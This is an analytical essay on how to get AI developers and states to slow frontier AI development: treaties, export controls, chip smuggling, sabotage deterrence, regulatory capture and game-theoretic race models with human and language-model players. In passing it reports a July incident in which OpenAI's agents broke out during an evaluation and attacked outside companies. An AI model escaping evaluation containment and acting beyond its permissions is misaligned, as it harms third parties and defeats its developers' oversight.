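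National law works well against a company that refuses, which must then comply, fight in court or move abroad. The law has no direct effect on a state that refuses, so supporters of national law add measures to hold that state back. Amodei wants to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, protect models better against theft, and stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also backs three bills, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

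Whether this is enough depends on how far the holdouts lag behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years. It argues that safety rules would cost too little to matter.

Amodei's speed limit is a stricter test of that claim than most safety rules. Suppose American developers produce a much more capable model every six months, and all progress stops during a 90-day wait. Each generation then takes nine months, so they move at two-thirds of their old speed. A rival that works independently would gain four months on them every year, closing a one-year lead in three years and a two-year lead in six. The real loss should be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

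But a three-month lead would be gone in nine months. Hot Air objects that the law would bind only American companies and that a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by just 0.6 points on one index. The small gap is a reason to doubt that the lead is still as long as two years, though it does not show how many months separate the two developers.

The New Indian Express objects that Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. Chip controls can slow a rival, but a rival that fears a catastrophe has its own reason to stop. The two approaches may also conflict, since a government that suspects its competitor of using safety to hold it back will be harder to convince of the danger.

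### A treaty or a ban first

National law alone may only move the collective action problem from companies to governments. A government that slows its own companies bears the cost while other countries share the benefit, and it cannot easily check whether other governments are slowing theirs. This is the main reason for seeking an international agreement first.

Some advocates want binding rules that cover only the worst uses of AI. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. According to CoinGeek, the campaign doesn't endorse a specific list of prohibitions, but its examples include letting AI systems control nuclear launches and releasing cyber-offensive agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

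ControlAI goes further, comparing superintelligent AI to nerve gas and arguing that no private person, company or government should try to build it. A ban could also begin in one country. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 4 September 2026. Without foreign participation, an American ban would have the same problem with other states as any national law, but the problem would be more severe because American companies would stop entirely.

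Governments have asked for something milder. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 22 political leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Commission. They want developers to test models before deployment and admit independent evaluators, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross defined thresholds.

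The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the leaders as urging binding measures, but their statement is not itself binding. It creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the statement does not explicitly call for a slowdown either. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. The call therefore adds almost nothing to coverage, though it suggests that many governments would join a treaty if the leading AI powers negotiated one.

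A treaty does not bind a state that refuses to ratify it. Its members could deny that state chips or access to their markets, but supporters of national law would use the same tools. These tools would work better if more countries used them, except against the United States, which controls much of the technology that the others would be withholding.

Amodei would work up to a treaty gradually. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thinks the easiest agreement would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Common testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. The New Indian Express also lists a full pause as the top level. For the speed limit, Amodei draws on Cold War treaties that capped each side's missiles while preserving deterrence.

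The New Indian Express replies that outsiders cannot measure an AI's rate of self-improvement the way satellites can count missiles. It points to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. By that precedent, an AI treaty might have to leave out the internal research that Amodei most wants to slow.

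The London think tank Chatham House thinks enforceable agreements are currently politically untenable for both the United States and China. The United States can regulate its own industry, so it gains little from an international constraint. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The two governments did agree in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is useful, but the agreement does not provide for inspections or limit what either side may build.

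### Law is slow, and states defect too

Supporters of voluntary frameworks can accept most of the argument about incentives and still object that binding rules will arrive too late. Amodei himself, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The EU's AI Act took years to negotiate. In America, Democrats may pass a bill next year, but President Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown and could veto it.

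Chatham House suspects that durable international rules may emerge only in response to a crisis, when inaction is clearly worse than coordination. Those rules would come in time only if the crisis were serious enough to change minds but not yet the catastrophe they were meant to prevent. The July attack on outside companies has led to essays, a voluntary accord and a hotline, but no federal law so far.

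Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of a federal framework but said his company did not need legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is a fair point about a company's own safeguards, but it doesn't address the worry that a rival will decline to adopt them.

The other reply is that states, like companies, break their promises. The United States has withdrawn from climate accords and the World Health Organization. France and Germany lobbied successfully to weaken the AI Act's requirements for foundation models, citing competitiveness. This objection is stronger against a treaty than against a national law, because a company that breaks the law can be taken to court, but only other states can hold a state to account for leaving a treaty.

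### Voluntary practice as a first draft of the law

Voluntary measures may also shape the rules that later replace them. In Lawfare, some contributors to a July 2023 white paper recall introducing the term "frontier" AI models together with academics, think tanks and companies. Legislators now debate which models the term should cover. The red lines campaign similarly argues that red lines are feasible because the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already implement some.

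Amodei hopes that Anthropic's recent measures will show legislators how pacing might work in practice. A 14-day wait could reveal, for example, how much research stops when a company can't use its best model, and which exceptions safety teams need. A legislature with this information could write a better rule requiring a wait of 60 or 90 days. Laws can also lead to voluntary commitments. After the EU passed its AI law, most major AI companies agreed to follow a non-binding code of practice that explains how to comply with it.

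Mowshowitz doubts that voluntary practices will remain careful once they become law. He values the risk reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google publish, but he cannot see how to specify a mandatory report that xAI or Meta could not easily game. Anthropic already maintains a framework to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and a separate policy of its own. An informative report can become a formality when a company only wants to satisfy a regulator. He argues that a law needs someone with the power to reject bad reports, and that no voluntary practice can demonstrate this power in advance.

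Large companies may also shape the law to suit themselves. Malone News, a partisan source, compares AI with the American meat industry. The big Chicago packers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it helped them regain European markets that had restricted American meat. When Congress strengthened the system in 1906, they fought mainly to keep the government paying for inspections, and they won. Their smaller competitors had to meet the federal requirements too. An AI developer that adopts safety duties early could hope for a similar advantage, since a law modelled on its own practices would cost it little and its rivals much more.

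## The case against aiming for global adoption

Some people think it is wrong to aim to cover every capable AI developer, whether through markets or governments. Many of them doubt that China would accept shared obligations, and would rather stop it from building the most capable systems first. Others expect society to adapt to dangerous AI as it has adapted to other technologies, or suspect that safety rules mainly protect the companies that help write them.

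### Keeping a lead

Export controls target chips because they are the hardest AI input to replace. A developer needs tens of thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model. American companies design most of the best ones, and a few companies in allied countries make them with equipment that China cannot yet produce. The US government requires a licence to export the most advanced chips and chipmaking tools, and generally refuses one for China. A Chinese developer can still hire excellent researchers and collect plenty of data, but with fewer chips it has to train smaller models and run fewer experiments.

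The fullest case for this approach is probably Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which describes two possible outcomes of the competition between America and China. It cites an analysis predicting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic argues that this advantage compounds, because more computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and the resulting models help build their successors. If America and its allies close the loopholes in the controls, they may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". A model released in America in 2028 would then have no Chinese equivalent until 2029 or 2030.

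This policy lengthens *L*, the holdout lag in the inequality between coverage and danger. Suppose American developers want to pause for six months while a Chinese rival keeps working. A rival six months behind would catch up during the pause, but one 18 months behind would still trail by a year. A long lead could make voluntary pacing much easier to accept. But chip controls don't oblige the leaders to use the extra time for safety, so the leaders would still need duties of their own. Anthropic competes with the companies that the controls hold back, which is a reason to treat its estimate with some caution.

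Some supporters of a lead still want global adoption. Amodei wants democracies to share chips with one another, deny them to outsiders and gradually admit any country willing to meet the coalition's standards. He writes that ideally the entire world would eventually join. In his plan the lead comes before the agreement, and access to chips is the incentive to join. Anthropic likewise expects safety talks with China to go best when America is far ahead.

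### How chips reach China anyway

Some advanced chips have gone to China with American permission. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that President Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Among other conditions, shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending in October. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

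Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. Beijing restricts their import to encourage companies to use domestic processors. Chinese industrial policy was therefore having some of the same effect as an American export control.

Smugglers supply many of the chips that licences don't cover. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the report of the H200 stock in Hong Kong is right, that stock would nearly equal Epoch's central estimate of the total smuggled by then, since an H200 computes about as fast as an H100.

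Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers by the volume each one handled, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates agree fairly well, but both rest on guesses about hidden activity. Epoch thinks that between 10% and 80% of diverted chips are discovered, and two alleged schemes account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in its database of diversion cases.

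In one of those schemes, three people connected to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to Chinese customers. The Justice Department unsealed an indictment of the three, including a co-founder, in March. The case prompted FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). The allegations are unproven, but they illustrate a problem for any framework that asks sellers to screen their own customers, because the people screening may profit from a sale they should block.

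Smaller purchases are even harder to police. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. The sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts.

Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 rule stopped them buying the best chips through third countries, but did not expressly cover renting time on chips in a foreign data centre. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the largest importers of advanced AI chips.

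On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department released an interim rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that suppliers would need a licence when they know that a data centre will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 chip scores just under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them, far too few to train a frontier model. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover computing services. The department had also supported a bill to give it this authority, so a court might decide that it lacked the authority to issue the rule.

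A study published in November adds physical evidence that Chinese developers use chips they cannot legally import. Before training starts, software fills a model with random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on how many processing units the chip has. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have 132 of these units, while its newer Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group, recovered traces of the original numbers from published Chinese models. Mahadik reports in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (2026) that six models from four companies, including DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, matched Blackwell chips. The match disappeared when the researchers tried different numbers of processing units, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. The method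 cannot show where the chips were, so the companies may have rented them abroad.

These leaks weaken the controls without making them useless. Epoch notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would not pay if they had an equally good alternative. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, saying that the November rule "sets everyone back in China". He has an interest in arguing against the rule, but his complaint suggests that Chinese chips were not good enough.

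Critics say that controls create the competitor they are supposed to hold back. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) argues that China responded to the 2022 restrictions by investing billions of dollars in its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing's main programmes began years earlier and that Chinese chipmakers remain far behind. The Huawei figures support Anthropic for now, but they are weak evidence about the 2030s. A three-year lead may be enough for someone who expects a dangerous system by 2028, but it may not justify strengthening a competitor for someone who expects one in 2040.

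### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, lets a developer benefit from a rival's chips without obtaining any. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models, and OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice.

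Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. Anthropic cites a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" that the country's developers rely on, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut. These statements are good evidence that distillation happens, but weaker evidence that Chinese developers would fall far behind without it.

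Stopping distillation could also make a later American pause less effective. An American pause partly slows a developer that mainly copies American models. If that developer has to learn to work independently, it may start further behind, but the pause will delay it less.

Companies would need to cooperate to stop copying, because a copier blocked by one developer can open accounts with another. Anthropic wants American companies to share technical information about suspicious use for this reason. Chip controls also require data centre operators to find out who their customers really are, and allied governments to apply similar rules to their own chipmaking equipment. Keeping a lead therefore depends on cooperation among companies and states, even though the main target country never joins.

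### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a more forceful way to restrain a holdout, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin by spying on it, then secretly interfere with training runs, openly attack the data centre or its power supply with cyberweapons, and finally bomb the data centre. Each state would expect this response and so would have less reason to make the attempt.

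Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already close to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), because data centres are vulnerable to sabotage and no state would calmly let a rival gain complete superiority. MAIM doesn't depend on a treaty or goodwill, so it could in principle restrain even a government that accepted no safety obligations.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works differently from the nuclear deterrence its name recalls. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state practising MAIM has to strike before its rival finishes building a dangerous system, so it needs to know how close the rival is. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state could miss a real breakthrough, or attack over an imaginary one. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also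 questioned the nuclear analogy in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025).

Sabotage looks more useful for delaying one very large training run than for stopping a model that already exists, because a developer can keep copies of a finished model in several places. Outsiders may also be unable to detect a breakthrough in algorithms, and sabotaging a country with nuclear weapons is dangerous.

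Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states reduce the risk of misjudgment by making clear which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection. These measures depend on voluntary cooperation between rivals. A state that admitted inspectors to prove it was not seeking dominance would be accepting one of the main duties of a safety framework, though it would be responding to a threat rather than a reward.

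### Adapting to the danger

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the world faces a deadline that would justify these measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and argue that AI's effects will take decades to unfold. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products, persuading people to use them and reorganising institutions around them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

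Their main evidence about AI itself was an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but their use came to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old, but they still illustrate that a model can improve much faster than the organisations around it change.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put much of the protection outside the model. An email provider can block a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, and a bank can require a second check before it moves money. They prefer this resilience to nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful models in a few trusted hands. If nonproliferation fails once and a dangerous model spreads, a society that relied on it may have no other defence. Resilience also protects against models from holdouts, because a well-defended network is harder to break into whether the attacker uses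 a Chinese or an American model.

Software security provides some encouraging evidence, because a capability that looked dangerous in an attacker's hands was also very useful to defenders. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

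But defenders benefited because Anthropic chose to let them use the model first. If it had released the weights immediately, attackers could have started searching for the same bugs on the same day as defenders. The advantage ends when somebody outside the arrangement builds a comparable model. If that takes four months and a hospital needs a year to update its systems, the hospital is exposed for eight months.

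The July attack by OpenAI's agents is harder to reconcile with the theory of slow diffusion, because the agents broke out during an evaluation and the harm did not depend on customers adopting anything. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the economic damage was small and that ordinary security measures, such as better isolation and monitoring, might have prevented the attack. They also distinguish what a system can do from its power to affect the world, and a developer's report that a model has crossed a threshold is mainly about what the model can do. Still, if AI systems start doing most of the research at the companies that build them, the slow reorganisation of hospitals and factories won't delay the next model much.

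Resilience also looks weaker against biological weapons. Amodei thinks severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can develop, manufacture and administer a vaccine that quickly.

This view requires less of a voluntary framework than the others do. Developers would have to report incidents promptly and probably give defenders early access to models with new offensive abilities, but they would not have to slow down together or keep every capable model out of public hands. Even a partial framework would then be useful, because everyone can fix a vulnerability once one developer reports it.

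### Rules that protect large companies

The fear of regulatory capture is that a company will use public rules to hold back its competitors. In August, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, called the idea of testing models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He warned that models would wait in line while China moved ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

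Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is suspicious of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", he said, according to The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson described this as his personal opinion and did not directly name Anthropic. In the same article, Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to letting a small group of commercially aligned companies write the rules.

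Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains how a safety duty could have this effect. The cost of an audit is largely fixed, so an audit that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. Legal liability, by contrast, grows with the harm a product does. Townhall therefore finds it telling that Amodei's September essay asks for audits and doesn't mention product liability. His November essay weakens this argument because it opposes protecting companies from liability in return for compliance.

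The usual reply is to limit the duties to the largest developers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit everyone, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Companies below the threshold would pay nothing, while a company that spends $1 billion on a training run could cover a $20 million audit by adding 2% to that budget.

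This answers much of the objection about cost, but a fixed threshold can catch more companies over time. Suppose the law covers only models as large as today's largest, and every company's training runs grow fourfold each year. A startup that now uses one-sixteenth as much computing power as the leaders will cross the threshold in two years, although it will still be just as far behind them. A regulator could raise the threshold each year to keep small companies exempt, but then a model that was dangerous in 2026 could be exempt in 2028, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on its rank.

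A threshold would not protect open-weight developers from a safety standard that no published model can meet. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can do none of these things. Townhall names Meta as the competitor most exposed to federal approval because of its open models. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year and could easily afford an audit, but it could not make its open models meet such a standard. The standard might be justified for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would also remove a cheap alternative to Anthropic's and OpenAI's products.

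The White House Accord shows how voluntary duties might later become barriers for other companies. AI Central argues that the accord's six signatories promised internal controls they already had, and that the text suggests turning these measures into law over time. The signatories would then have written rules that suited them and complied before anyone else had to. But they include Meta, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, which disagree about open models and regulation, so it would be surprising if they all wanted the same barrier.

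Barriers to entry might also make the world safer. In the simple model of ten builders, each builder outside the duties has a 30% chance of producing a dangerous system. The chance that at least one does so is 66% with three such builders and 30% with one. A rule that discouraged two of the three from entering would reduce the danger even if its supporters wanted it for selfish reasons, so evidence about motives can't settle whether a rule is worth having. The rule would also concentrate power in fewer companies, and it would do nothing about builders abroad.

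Ferguson does not think a few developers have already closed the market. In August he called competition among them "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He saw greater risks in the supply of chips, energy and construction. If entry is becoming cheaper, a fixed compliance cost will make up a larger share of the cost of entering, which strengthens his later warning. But a safety framework would also have to cover more developers.

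Sacks wants companies to act voluntarily, without asking for a law in return. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reports that he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" when they called for a slower pace in September. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and could slow its pace themselves. He said they already have commercial reasons to do so, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge lawsuits and customers prefer predictable models.

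Anthropic's six-week postponement in November partly meets his challenge. But two companies can control the speed of AI development only while everyone else is well behind them. Townhall puts the gap between the best closed models and Meta's open ones at about four months. If that is right and Meta works independently, a six-week delay leaves Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but a six-month pause would let a company that had promised nothing overtake them both.

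## Models of when a developer gains by holding back

A company that pauses may lose its lead if its rivals keep going, but it may lose nothing if they pause too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, can help show when a developer would gain by holding back. The answer depends largely on whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game.

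### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

Supporters of binding rules see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If they are right, promises don't help, because a developer that trusts its rival to hold back still does better by racing. A pact can work only if somebody punishes developers that break it or rewards those that keep it.

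In a coordination game, a developer prefers to race if its rival races, but to hold back if its rival does too, perhaps because a reckless victory is too dangerous to be worth having. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are then both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither developer gains by changing course alone. Drivers keep to the same side of the road for a similar reason, even without police.

In a coordination game, a voluntary pact can hold without enforcement because the developers already want to hold back together. Each only needs enough confidence that the other will, which a signature or a shared start date could provide.

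The formal theory began with a pessimistic model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which developers skimp on safety in order to win. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, the danger in this model increases when developers know more about each other's progress. The model also assumes that a catastrophe harms a developer no more than winning benefits it, which makes restraint harder to justify. The Anh Han and colleagues later studied how incentives and regulation change the amount of unsafe behaviour in a simplified race, and in 2022 they presented voluntary safety commitments as a way to avoid over-regulation. Others have since argued that the race is closer to a coordination game, because racing also makes war between great powers and loss of control more likely.

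### Both games in one race

The same race can be a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, depending on how much risk the winner bears. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) designed a race in which only that risk varies.

Two players each run a company. In every round, they choose simultaneously between Safe development, which moves them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moves them one and a half. Unsafe also earns more immediately. Two Safe players get 1 point each per round, two Unsafe players get 2 each, and if they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players get 50 each.

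The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of this is a maximum risk *p* multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe. Tied players face this risk too, but losers do not.

Suppose for now that each player must choose one policy for the whole race. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{Both safe: } 50+9\times 1=59$$

$$\text{Racing against a safe rival: } (1-p)(100+9\times 2.4)=121.6(1-p)$$

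$$\text{Both racing: } (1-p)(50+9\times 2)=68(1-p)$$

$$\text{Safe against a racing rival: } 9\times 0.6=5.4$$

Mutual safety is stable when a player whose rival is safe does at least as well by being safe too. This requires 59 ≥ 121.6(1−*p*), so *p* must be at least about 0.515. Mutual racing is stable when a player whose rival races does at least as well by racing too. This requires 68(1−*p*) ≥ 5.4, so *p* must be at most about 0.921. Both outcomes are stable between these values.

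| Maximum risk *p* | Both safe | Racing against a safe rival | Both racing | Safe against a racing rival | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Racing is best, even jointly |
| 30% | 59 | 85.1 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Coordination game |
| 95% | 59 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 5.4 | Safety is best whatever the rival does |

The prisoner's dilemma therefore covers only the part of the range from about 13% to 51%. Below about 13%, the players have no reason to want a pact, because they earn more when they all race than when they all play safe.

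Even in the coordination game, a cautious player has to trust its rival. Let *q* be the probability that the rival will be safe. When *p* is 60%, being safe is the better bet if

$$59q+5.4(1-q)\geq 48.6q+27.2(1-q)$$

which requires *q* to be at least about 68%. The requirement falls to 29% when *p* is 75%, and to 3% when *p* is 90%. A pact that raised each player's confidence from 50% to 75% would make no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the 60% game it would be enough to change what both players do.

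Safe play is harder to sustain if players can change their behaviour during the race. Suppose one player always plays Safe and the other plays Unsafe once and Safe afterwards. That one round puts the second player half a step ahead for the rest of the race. In a nine-round race with *p* at 60%, the second player's risk of a setback is under 7%, and its expected payoff is about 103 points instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han find that once such strategies are available, always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the risk levels they studied.

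A player can protect itself by starting Safe and then copying its rival's previous move. This strategy is the only equilibrium when *p* is 90%, but at 60% the only stable strategies start with an Unsafe move. So a promise to be careful regardless of what others do invites small violations, and a promise to be careful as long as others are can still fail if the risk to the winner is moderate. Some of the stability at 90% comes from an unrealistic rule. A player who copies an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind and never faces a setback, but a real catastrophe could also harm the developer in second place.

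### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment, and assigned them to races with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players knew the risk and could see each other's past choices and progress. They played for real money, with a bonus of at most £5 for the whole session.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but after the opening round, players chose Unsafe almost equally often, 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The researchers later added a 10% version, in which players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. This group differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation, which is usually considered a small effect. The difference was not statistically significant in regressions that accounted for players' characteristics and for the fact that they played in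 pairs. The groups also differed in makeup, with 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group coming from South Africa.

The high rate of Unsafe play at 90% is surprising because two players who always race can expect only 6.8 points each, compared with 59 if both are safe. Players' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

The rival's previous move was a better predictor. In the main regressions, which use 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of playing Unsafe were roughly twice as high after the rival had played Unsafe. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed. In the regression they had planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others overall, the odds were only about a third higher and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Some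 of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs that were reckless throughout.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, being one step further ahead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers left out the player's opening choice. When a player had just played Unsafe and their rival had played Safe, the estimate was a slight increase in those odds instead.

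If companies behave like these players, a careful company might encourage care in others, but a reckless one could just as easily set off a race. The experiment doesn't test a voluntary pact, because the players were anonymous and had no way to make one. An AI company also has years to study its rivals and can announce its intentions.

### Language models in the same race

Language models varied widely in how often they chose Unsafe in this race. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested seven models in two-player races and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time, and the human average was 56%.

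The models responded to risk differently, which these averages don't show. After a safe opening, Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which is fairly close to the best strategy given the payoffs. GPT-5-nano was cautious at every risk level. Gemini 3 Flash played Unsafe every time at 10% and 54% of the time at 90%. GPT-5.4-nano nearly matched the human average, but its choices were much harder to predict from its rival's previous move.

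These strategies are not a reliable guide to what AI systems would do if they ran AI companies. Most of the models were small and inexpensive, although the paper's title calls them frontier models. The results also depended heavily on a few words in the prompt. In the models given this test, changing the description of the company's executive from very risk-averse to very risk-seeking raised the Unsafe share by 50 to 98 percentage points.

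Some models may not follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race after a move and 17% of those that required calculating an expected payoff. Anyone who wanted to test a proposed pact by having language models simulate the companies would first have to rule out such mistakes.

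### Why companies might pause near the threshold and race beyond it

In the experiment, *p* stays the same for the whole race, but the danger from AI probably depends on how far models are ahead of the methods for making them safe. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising companies that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or in society's preparedness, rises at a constant rate slower than full speed.

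There is no danger as long as both companies' models stay below the threshold. Once the more capable company's model is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. The risk comes from the models that already exist, so it continues during a pause until safety catches up.

The companies may stop just above the threshold but keep racing far beyond it. Just above it, a short pause makes them safe, and they can then advance together at the speed of safety research. Far above it, they would have to give up growth for a long time and would still risk disaster for most of that time. Beyond some distance, eventual safety is no longer worth the delay.

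The calculation is simple if the two companies are equally capable and the risk is the same everywhere above the threshold. Let *x* be their distance above it, *g* the speed of safety progress, *λ* the rate at which disasters happen and *r* the rate at which the companies discount future profits. A company's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. As multiples of current profits, pausing together and racing together are worth

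$$V_{\text{pause}}(x)=\frac{1-e^{-(r+\lambda)x/g}}{r+\lambda}+\frac{e^{-(r+\lambda)x/g}}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}$$

$$V_{\text{race}}=\frac{1}{r-\alpha+\beta+\lambda}$$

The first term in the formula for pausing is the profit earned during the wait. The second is the value of safe growth afterwards, discounted for the delay and for the chance that disaster comes first.

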